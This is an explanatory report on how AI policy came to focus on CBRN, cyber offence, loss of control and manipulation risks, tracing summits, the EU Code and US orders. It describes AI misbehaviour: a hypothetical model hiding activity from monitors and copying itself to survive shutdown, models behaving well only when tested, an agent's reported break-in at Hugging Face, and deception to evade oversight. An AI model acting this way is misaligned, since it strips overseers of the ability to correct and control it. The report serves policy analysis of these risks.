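# How AI oversight came to centre on four catastrophic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation

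## What are the four risk categories, and what do the key terms mean?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have built much of the oversight of advanced artificial intelligence around four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. All four concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, and especially frontier models, which are the most capable of their time.

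Documents with very different origins name nearly the same dangers. In November 2023 the governments at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, issued a declaration on the particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of that summit, covers all four risks, but only the biological and chemical part of CBRN. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for AI developers that lists all four. Two months later California enacted a law on frontier models. The legislature's opening findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", but not manipulation. Explaining this overlap takes some care with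 words, since "systemic risk" or "loss of control" may mean different things in different documents.

### The four categories

The fullest definitions are in Appendix 1.4 of the EU Code's safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

**CBRN** risks come from enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. A model raises such a risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve. Specialists call this extra ability "uplift" and measure it against the tools people already have. For example, a model might give someone with little laboratory training who wants to start an outbreak the expert guidance that would once have required a skilled accomplice. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released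 models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out this kind of help to novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that the models provide it. It is still hard to assess how far material obstacles would hold a novice back.

**Cyber offence.** The same two tests, lower barriers and greater impact, apply to large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure. A criminal group might use AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) to search for weaknesses in hospital software and then lock the records of hundreds of hospitals in one night. The evidence is firmer than for CBRN. Criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders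 will gain more, because a system's owner can use the same tool to find and repair flaws.

**Loss of control** is, in the EU wording, the risk that humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment (a model pursues something other than what people intend), deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. For example, a model that runs much of a company's research computing could hide some of its activity from the monitoring software and copy itself to machines that the staff do not know about, so that switching off the original would leave the copies running.

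Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Drawing on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026 an AI agent that ran on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes this as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The incident fits the EU phrase about reliable direction well enough, but it fits the stricter definition less well because people may still be able to switch off an agent that has done something they did not want.

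**Harmful manipulation** is the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, where the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. In the weeks before an election, for example, a campaign could use AI to hold long, friendly conversations with millions of voters, adapting each conversation to what the voter has revealed, without telling them that they are talking to a machine. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content, but Bengio and colleagues found that it was not yet widely used for manipulation in the real world.

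The EU definition emphasises influence that people cannot detect, which may be too narrow an emphasis. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, told Soares that AI has significant persuasive power even over users who know they are talking to a chatbot. Companies are still working out how to apply the category. At the third meeting of their taskforce, the Code's signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

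CBRN and cyber offence risks come mainly from people using a model, usually with the intent to cause harm. Loss of control is a failure of the model or of the oversight around it, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. California's legislators drew this distinction when they wrote of "malicious uses and malfunctions". Bengio and colleagues sort risks under almost the same two headings and place manipulation under malicious use. But manipulation can also be a malfunction, as when a model misleads its users or overseers without anyone asking it to.

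The difference matters for prevention. A developer can help prevent misuse by vetting its customers and training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but vetting does little about a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The categories also overlap. The CBRN definition includes accidents, and experts saw the Hugging Face break-in as an example of both loss of control and cyberattack.

### Capability, propensity and harm

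A capability is what a model can do, a propensity is what it tends to do, and a harm is what happens to people, property or institutions as a result. Public discussion often confuses the three. Appendix 1.3 of the Code separates them by listing 14 capabilities, including offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight, and ten propensities, including "power-seeking" and collusion with other AI systems. It also lists a group of circumstances that includes affordances. These are the opportunities that a model's setting gives it, such as access to tools, the number of users and the level of human supervision.

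These are sources of risk rather than harms in themselves. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk in EU law as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In the hospital example, a model may be able to find flaws in software (capability) and inclined to pursue a task past the limits of its instructions (propensity). If its operator also connects it to the internet without supervision (affordance), an attack that no human planned becomes more likely. Closer supervision would make the attack less likely even if the model's capabilities stayed the same.

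Testers have to weigh these sources differently for each category. In a CBRN attack the human supplies the intention, so the main questions are how much the model can contribute and how easily a user can get around its refusals. For loss of control, the model's own tendencies matter far more, and they are also harder to observe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and a model that can do this may behave well only during tests.

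Developers watch for the harms on the short list largely by measuring what models can do. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could contribute to an attack, but not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would cause.

### Severe, systemic and catastrophic risk

"Severe risk" is a diplomatic term that has been prominent since the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, where companies promised to set thresholds beyond which such risks would be intolerable. "Systemic risk" is a legal term in the EU's AI Act for a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. "Catastrophic risk" in US state law means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or very large property damage from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of a few things listed in the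 law.

"Systemic risk" causes the most confusion. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, such as disruption of the labour market, and they note that the EU uses the term differently. The EU classes an AI-assisted biological attack as a systemic risk, while the report classes it as a malicious-use risk.

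### Four kinds of instrument

The documents that list these risks also differ in how binding they are. A **declaration**, such as the one from Bletchley, records what governments agree on and places no duty on any company. Its effects are indirect. For example, the Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which contains no specific policy recommendations.

A **voluntary commitment** is a promise by a company. It is usually a safety framework, a published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from the company's models. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Each company chooses what its framework contains and can rewrite it. California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but found that not all of these developers reported consistently or in enough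 detail to protect the public.

A **code of practice tied to a law** has more force than its voluntary status suggests. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act leaves open what this means in practice. The Code supplies the detail. Companies that sign can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has refused.

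A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) explains that non-signatories must show compliance by other means, for instance by analysing the gaps between their own measures and those in the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the same terms then apply to it. The four listed risks therefore serve as a point of comparison even for companies that never signed the Code.

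A **statute** binds a company whether or not it agrees. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a promise that a company could once have dropped is now enforceable. In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

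The Commission soon began to use these powers. On 24 August 2026, its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman who was asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

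### What follows when a document names a risk

Under the EU Code, companies must assess the four "specified systemic risks" on the list for every model that the chapter covers. They must also search for other systemic risks. Each company draws up candidates from five broad types, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers their nature and sources and decides which are systemic risks that stem from its model. If it concludes that there are none, it has no further work to do on these other risks except to describe its search to the AI Office.

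Once a risk is in scope, the company must write scenarios of how the harm could occur, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring the model after release. It must normally bring in independent evaluators too. Under the Code, 20 business days is an adequate minimum for most evaluations. The evaluation teams need expertise in the risk concerned, which a doctorate or three years of relevant work would typically demonstrate.

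The company must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. CSET observes that companies still choose their own risk tolerance, but that fixing it in advance prevents them from adjusting it when a release is due.

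Companies report the results to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, and update the report at least every six months for their most capable models unless little has changed. Before the Code, companies decided much of this for themselves. CSET cites an assessment in which fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

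The deadlines for reporting incidents depend instead on the harm that has occurred. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Cyber offence has its own deadline, and a CBRN attack would almost certainly trigger one of the others. Manipulation fits least well, because a campaign that shifted the beliefs of millions of voters might not injure anyone or damage anything. A company would probably have to report such a campaign only if it also infringed fundamental-rights obligations under EU law.

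## Where did the list come from before the first AI summit?

In the six months before governments met at Bletchley in November 2023, researchers, AI companies, the White House, the British government and the G7 group of large democracies had all published lists of dangers from frontier AI. Weapons and cyber offence appeared on every list in some form. Loss of control went by several names, and manipulation appeared on only some lists. Several lists also included harms that are no longer central to frontier AI policy.

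### From nine capabilities to four examples

In May 2023, 21 researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes proposed testing general-purpose models for the worst harms they might cause. Their paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), argued that developers should test both what a model can do and whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, was a co-author.

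"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: "cyber-offense", "deception", "persuasion & manipulation", "political strategy", "weapons acquisition", "long-horizon planning", "AI development", "situational awareness" and "self-proliferation". Cyber offence already has its own entry. The weapons entry is broader than CBRN because it includes gaining access to existing weapons systems, although the example given is a bioweapon. Loss of control has no entry, but it could follow if a model combined several of the listed capabilities, for instance by deceiving its overseers, recognising when it is being tested and copying itself to outside computers.

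Shevlane and colleagues considered only "extreme" harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. They counted "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" as an example of such disruption. Structural risks depend heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces. They called these risks important but left them out because tests of a model reveal less about them. Their table therefore lists things worth testing in a model, which is a narrower set than the dangers of AI.

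Developers took up the idea quickly. In December 2023 Google's technical report on its new models, *Gemini* (2023), cited the paper as the source of its term "dangerous capabilities". Google's tests covered persuasion and deception, self-proliferation and CBRN risks, among others. Evaluators asked the models 50 adversarial questions in each of the biological, radiological and nuclear categories.

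A second paper reduced the long table to something close to the present list. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), first published in July, proposed rules for models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Seven of its 24 authors had also worked on the May paper. It gave four examples of capabilities dangerous enough to pose such risks: letting a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading "highly persuasive, individually tailored, multi-modal disinformation", causing catastrophic harm through offensive cyber capabilities, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation".

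The authors described these as "just a few salient possibilities", and their evidence was mostly about the future. They wrote that the models of the day did not yet appear to have such capabilities. One of their main pieces of evidence on chemical weapons was an experiment in which a drug-discovery system proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, but their definition of frontier AI excluded specialised systems like this one.

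### The companies' promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find their flaws. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would give significant attention to five topics:

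- "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as lower barriers to developing or using weapons
- "Cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- "The effects of system interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems
- The capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate"
- "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination"

The commitments omitted nuclear weapons and manipulation. The companies promised to develop watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated audio and video, but these help people recognise synthetic content and do not measure how persuasive a model is. Self-replication was the only listed topic that clearly concerned loss of control. The commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4.

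Two months later, Anthropic turned part of this list into a company policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), in force from 19 September, names two sources of catastrophic risk. One is "misuse", such as CBRN and cyber threats. The other is "autonomy and replication", where a model spreads and acts against the intentions of its designers or users. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. It left misinformation, bias and toxicity to its other safety work. It also excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" from the policy, though it called them important.

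The policy required Anthropic to apply stricter security and deployment measures if a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication. If Anthropic could not yet meet those requirements, it would pause training or delay release.

### The weeks before the summit

The British government, as host, set the summit's scope almost as narrowly. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, published in September, focused on misuse, with biological and cyber attacks among the examples, and on loss of control. Some critics objected to the word "frontier". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that shielded existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

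The UK government's background paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, was much broader. It was published in October and has three headings, "societal harms", "misuse" and "loss of control". Societal harms include bias, disruption of the labour market and a degraded information environment. Misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The paper calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and describes two ways it might happen. People could gradually hand over control of important decisions until they can no longer take it back, or AI systems could actively seek influence.

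Manipulation, now a single category, appears in all three parts of this paper. The paper treats deliberate disinformation campaigns as misuse, the accidental spread of falsehoods as a societal harm, and a model's ability to manipulate people as one of the means by which it might escape control. As evidence of that ability, it cites an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated model and, in a later survey, agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. The paper also treats autonomous replication, which had been a separate topic in the White House commitments, as another route to loss of control.

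OpenAI's list came closest to today's four risks. As part of its contribution to the summit, the company announced a team to track catastrophic risks. Its *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists "individualized persuasion", "cybersecurity", CBRN threats and "autonomous replication and adaptation". Replacing the last item with "loss of control" would give today's list. OpenAI also invited the public to suggest less obvious forms of catastrophic misuse, and about 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, including online radicalisation and political influence.

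On 30 October the G7 instead lengthened the White House list. Its voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* names seven risks. Four are CBRN (including the nuclear part, which the White House list omitted), offensive cyber capabilities, dangers to health and safety, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The other three are societal risks such as bias, "threats to democratic values and human rights", and chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city". The code includes disinformation as an example under democratic values and does not list loss of control separately.

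Much of the wording of the G7 code of conduct comes from the July commitments. Both texts ask developers to consider cyber capabilities "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". Inflection AI, one of the seven companies that first made the July commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code "builds on existing commitments".

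### Executive Order 14110

On the same day President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It put the short list into a legal definition. Under section 3(k), an AI model is a "dual-use foundation model" if it meets five conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns from raw data without human labels.
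- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

Three examples follow the last condition. The first is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The second is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" through the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The third is making it possible to evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

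The three examples are CBRN, cyber operations and evasion of human control, with no mention of manipulation. The words "such as" before the examples allow for other risks. The control example is narrower than most definitions of loss of control because it requires deception or obfuscation. It would not obviously cover a model that openly resisted shutdown, or the gradual handover of decisions in the British paper.

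A final sentence adds models whose developers have built in safeguards against dangerous uses. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained that users can remove such safeguards with further training, sometimes for a few hundred dollars.

These examples closely resemble three of the four in Anderljung and colleagues' paper (the order has no counterpart to the fourth, personalised disinformation), and the phrase about deception and obfuscation is almost identical. The order's drafters may well have drawn on the paper. But Anderljung and colleagues revised it in November, after the order appeared, so the shared wording alone does not prove who borrowed from whom.

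Developers of models that met the definition had to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results to the government. Until officials set permanent criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order also named interim topics for red-team reports, and these do not match the definition. They are biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", and self-replication. The third more likely refers to tool use than to manipulation. The four topics appear in the same sequence as in the July commitments, with bias and discrimination removed.

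The order was far broader elsewhere. Its opening section mentions fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers, and its guiding principles cover civil rights, consumers and privacy. The Biden administration therefore listed many harms for AI in general but only a few for the most powerful models.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but its categories remained in use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills and found that all of them covered CBRN risks and cyberattacks and that most added loss of control. Many of them also use a high training-compute threshold inspired by the order. Trump's order on advanced AI, signed in June 2026, contains some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

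### What later lists left out

Some items from 2023 are now part of a larger category. Self-replication was a separate topic for the White House, the G7 and OpenAI, but the EU Code treats it as a possible cause of loss of control. Tool use, which the July commitments also listed separately, is now one of the circumstances that can make a model more dangerous. However, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on tests of frontier models, still lists self-replication, collusion and uncontrolled AI research as separate risks.

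Bias and discrimination appeared in the White House commitments, the British paper and the G7 code, but are not among the four risks. Nor are privacy, labour disruption or the chain reactions listed in the G7 code. Threats to democratic values are only partly covered, because harmful manipulation includes influence campaigns but not, for example, the use of AI to monitor political opponents. Companies may still identify some of these harms when they look for other systemic risks under the EU Code.

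### What each category inherited

The CBRN category comes from arms control. Separate treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons date from 1968, 1972 and 1993, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. Arms control is mainly concerned with proliferation, or who can obtain a weapon. The same concern appears in the 2023 documents on AI, which referred to "non-experts", "non-state actors" and lower "barriers to entry". The executive order also gave part of the work to established agencies. It told the Department of Energy, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, to build tools for detecting AI outputs that could pose nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and it called for better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

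Arms control is an imperfect fit for AI because it mostly restricts states and physical materials, whereas a model spreads knowledge and skill. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling the military uses of AI, points out that a widely used test of hazardous knowledge does not show whether a model can help someone carry out the necessary procedures. The four CBRN domains were also adopted together, although much of the early effort went into biology. Anthropic began with bioweapons, modelled its safety levels loosely on US rules for biological laboratories, and noted that some of the four domains would become more or less relevant to its tests over time.

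Governments already had legal powers and specialised agencies to deal with cyber offence. The executive order relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015. It used that emergency to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The order also drew on security practice in its attention to defensive uses of AI, requiring the defence and homeland security departments to test AI for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in government systems.

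The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British parliament's upper house, traces concern about loss of control to the early days of computer science. More recently, it has been a subject of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The core argument is that many unintended goals are easier to achieve with less human interference, so a badly trained system might resist control without being hostile to people. Shevlane and colleagues cited research from 2016 on systems that resist shutdown and from 2021 on power-seeking. Anthropic developed its replication tests with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had co-written the May paper, and his group, ARC Evals.

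Loss of control had much less institutional support than CBRN weapons and cyber offence. The executive order has separate sections on CBRN and cybersecurity, but none on loss of control. Security agencies took up the subject later. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, spoke of possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

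Manipulation joined the list mainly through research on how states and other groups spread disinformation. Researchers were first concerned that AI could produce convincing text cheaply. The British paper describes experiments in which people correctly judged whether a text was written by a large early model or a human only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. But human-made disinformation was already cheap, so lower costs alone might change little. The newer concern was that a model could tailor its arguments to each person and learn from millions of conversations.

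Disinformation researchers follow campaigns across populations, whereas AI developers test whether a model can persuade one person in a conversation, as Google did with Gemini. A persuasive model is not enough for a successful campaign, which also needs an audience and a way to reach it. The executive order treated disinformation as one of several societal harms and responded mainly with labels for AI-generated content. OpenAI put persuasion first on its list in October 2023 but later moved it out of its safety framework, a change it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

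## How did the summits and the International AI Safety Report spread the list?

At four summits between November 2023 and February 2026, a growing number of governments discussed the dangers of frontier AI, but their statements covered the four risks unevenly. The ministers' statement from Seoul in May 2024 came closest to the list's present wording, though it left out cyber offence. The statements from Paris and New Delhi name almost none of the four risks. The early summits also produced the *International AI Safety Report* and promises by companies to publish safety frameworks, both of which kept attention on the risks.

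### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first summit opened on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its code of conduct and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, took part. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, traces the "substantial risks" of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases where frontier systems "may amplify risks such as disinformation". They thought the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

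Each of today's four categories has a loose forerunner in this passage. The declaration mentions biotechnology, but not weapons or the chemical, radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN. "Cybersecurity" could refer to attacks that use AI or to attacks on AI systems. Disinformation appears as an existing problem that AI may make worse. A separate sentence mentions the ability to "manipulate content", which is different from manipulating people. The wording on control is closest to its later category, but it describes a cause (poor alignment with human intent) without saying what losing control would look like.

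The declaration also lists issues outside the short list that governments need to address, including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection, and calls all of them "critically important". Frontier risks stood out mainly because governments thought it "especially urgent" to understand them, given how fast and unpredictably the technology was changing. Each country could still classify risks according to its "national circumstances".

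The governments then agreed on an agenda to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Under the same agenda, each government would develop its own policies in response, with no commitment to a common list.

### Seoul, May 2024

Governments issued three texts at the Seoul summit, all reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on a declaration and an annex about cooperation in safety science, but neither mentions a specific catastrophic danger. The list appears in the third text, a ministerial statement that 27 countries and the EU signed on 22 May.

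In paragraph 1.3, ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This is a test of uplift, but "meaningfully" does not specify how much help is too much. The paragraph refers to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, the 2004 decision on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The ministers did not, however, mention nuclear or radiological risks.

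Paragraph 1.4 concerns a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". It says a model might do this by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or engaging in "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human permission. OpenAI had used the same phrase in its list seven months earlier. The paragraph on weapons, where a human would supply the intention, mentions only capability, not propensity.

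The ministers were also more tentative here, calling for more empirical data on the most advanced AI agents while accepting that developers already needed to prevent misuse and misalignment.

The ministers did not include cyber offence among the severe risks they named. Their nearest wording concerns how well a model withstands "malicious adversarial attacks", which are attacks on the AI rather than attacks carried out with it. The omission is striking because cybersecurity was one of only two domains that the Bletchley signatories had singled out. The ministers gave no reason for it in the statement. One possible reason is that treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, whereas many states have offensive cyber capabilities of their own and might not want to describe them as intolerable. That can be only part of the explanation, because the ministers did name the evasion of human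 oversight, which no treaty covered either.

Harmful manipulation is missing as a category too. Paragraph 1.4 treats manipulation as something a model might do to the people who supervise it, and the ministers did not mention campaigns aimed at voters or other large groups. They did write that governments must guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", so the two risks they named were examples. Still, paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 contain only about half of today's list.

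The signatories had also changed. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not been at Bletchley, signed in Seoul. China, Brazil and Ireland had been at Bletchley but did not sign the Seoul statement, although Ireland was indirectly included through the EU's signature. China attended the Seoul summit in person and joined the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but one of the two leading AI powers had still not signed the first intergovernmental statement to spell out severe risks from frontier models.

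The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, and the thresholds at which those risks would become severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May, a day before the ministers signed their statement, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists large American developers alongside Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai, a leading Chinese developer, agreed to the commitments even though the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.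 Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names no risk domains. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks focused on "severe risks", but each company would decide which risks were severe. Cybersecurity appears only as a way to protect unreleased models from theft, and "societal risks" appear as a subject for research.

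The promises were more specific about procedure. Each company would explain how it had chosen its thresholds, give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable, and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. But a company could define its threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, so two companies could set quite different thresholds for the same danger.

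One clause did give companies a reason to include part of the list. Thresholds were to "align with relevant international agreements" that bind a company's home government. Most governments have joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, so a framework that ignored these weapons would be hard to defend. It is much less clear which agreement would give a company reason to include loss of control or manipulation. Companies were also to seek input from their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

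Remarks that the British government published with the commitments suggest that the signatories had different dangers in mind, which the text was broad enough to accommodate. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, welcomed the industry's growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", in which he included misinformation, data security and bias. Beth Barnes, the head of the research organisation METR, hoped for international agreement on "red lines" where AI development would endanger public safety.

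Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe. Only the companies had promised to publish anything specific by a deadline, while the ministers had stated an "ambition" to develop proposals.

### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, is mostly about access, innovation, jobs and energy (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its backers launched a platform to support AI in the public interest, planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work, and welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use. They also wanted to prevent a few companies from dominating the market, which is a structural risk and not on the short list.

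The statement has one paragraph on trust and safety, in which the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". This is the closest the statement comes to manipulation, but information integrity is a broader and vaguer concern, since false information can spread without anyone intending to mislead. The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it does not contain the thresholds that the ministers had hoped to propose by then.

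Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States declined, as did the United Kingdom, which had convened the first summit, according to Hamrakura's *AI Action Summit Calls for Human-Centric Approach* (2025).

In February 2026 the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi went further in the same direction. Its declaration (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026) contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". Its seven themes include skills, science, economic growth and wider access to computing resources. A passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" supports voluntary, industry-led measures and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, but does not describe any danger they might guard against.

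The declaration attracted far more support than its predecessors. The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Other counts are slightly higher, such as the 91 countries and organisations in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, perhaps because some endorsed it later. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed it. They probably found it easier to agree on a text that was voluntary throughout and named no dangers.

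In New Delhi, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Indian developers also made new promises, called the "Frontier AI Impact Commitments". The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* describes these as plans to better measure the real-world economic use of AI and to better evaluate AI across languages and cultures. Neither replaces the thresholds promised in Seoul. Investment drew at least as much attention. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a "$200 billion boost".

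The summits' agenda broadened between Bletchley and New Delhi, but less smoothly than Singh, Ranjan and colleagues suggest in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. They describe a move from the "existential risks" of frontier AI to its real-world impact. However, the Bletchley Declaration does not use the word "existential" and gives considerable space to everyday harms. Seoul widened the agenda to innovation and inclusion, yet its ministers described severe risks more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley.

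The table compares the wording of the summit texts with the section titles of the scientific report that India's summit showcased.

| Text | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
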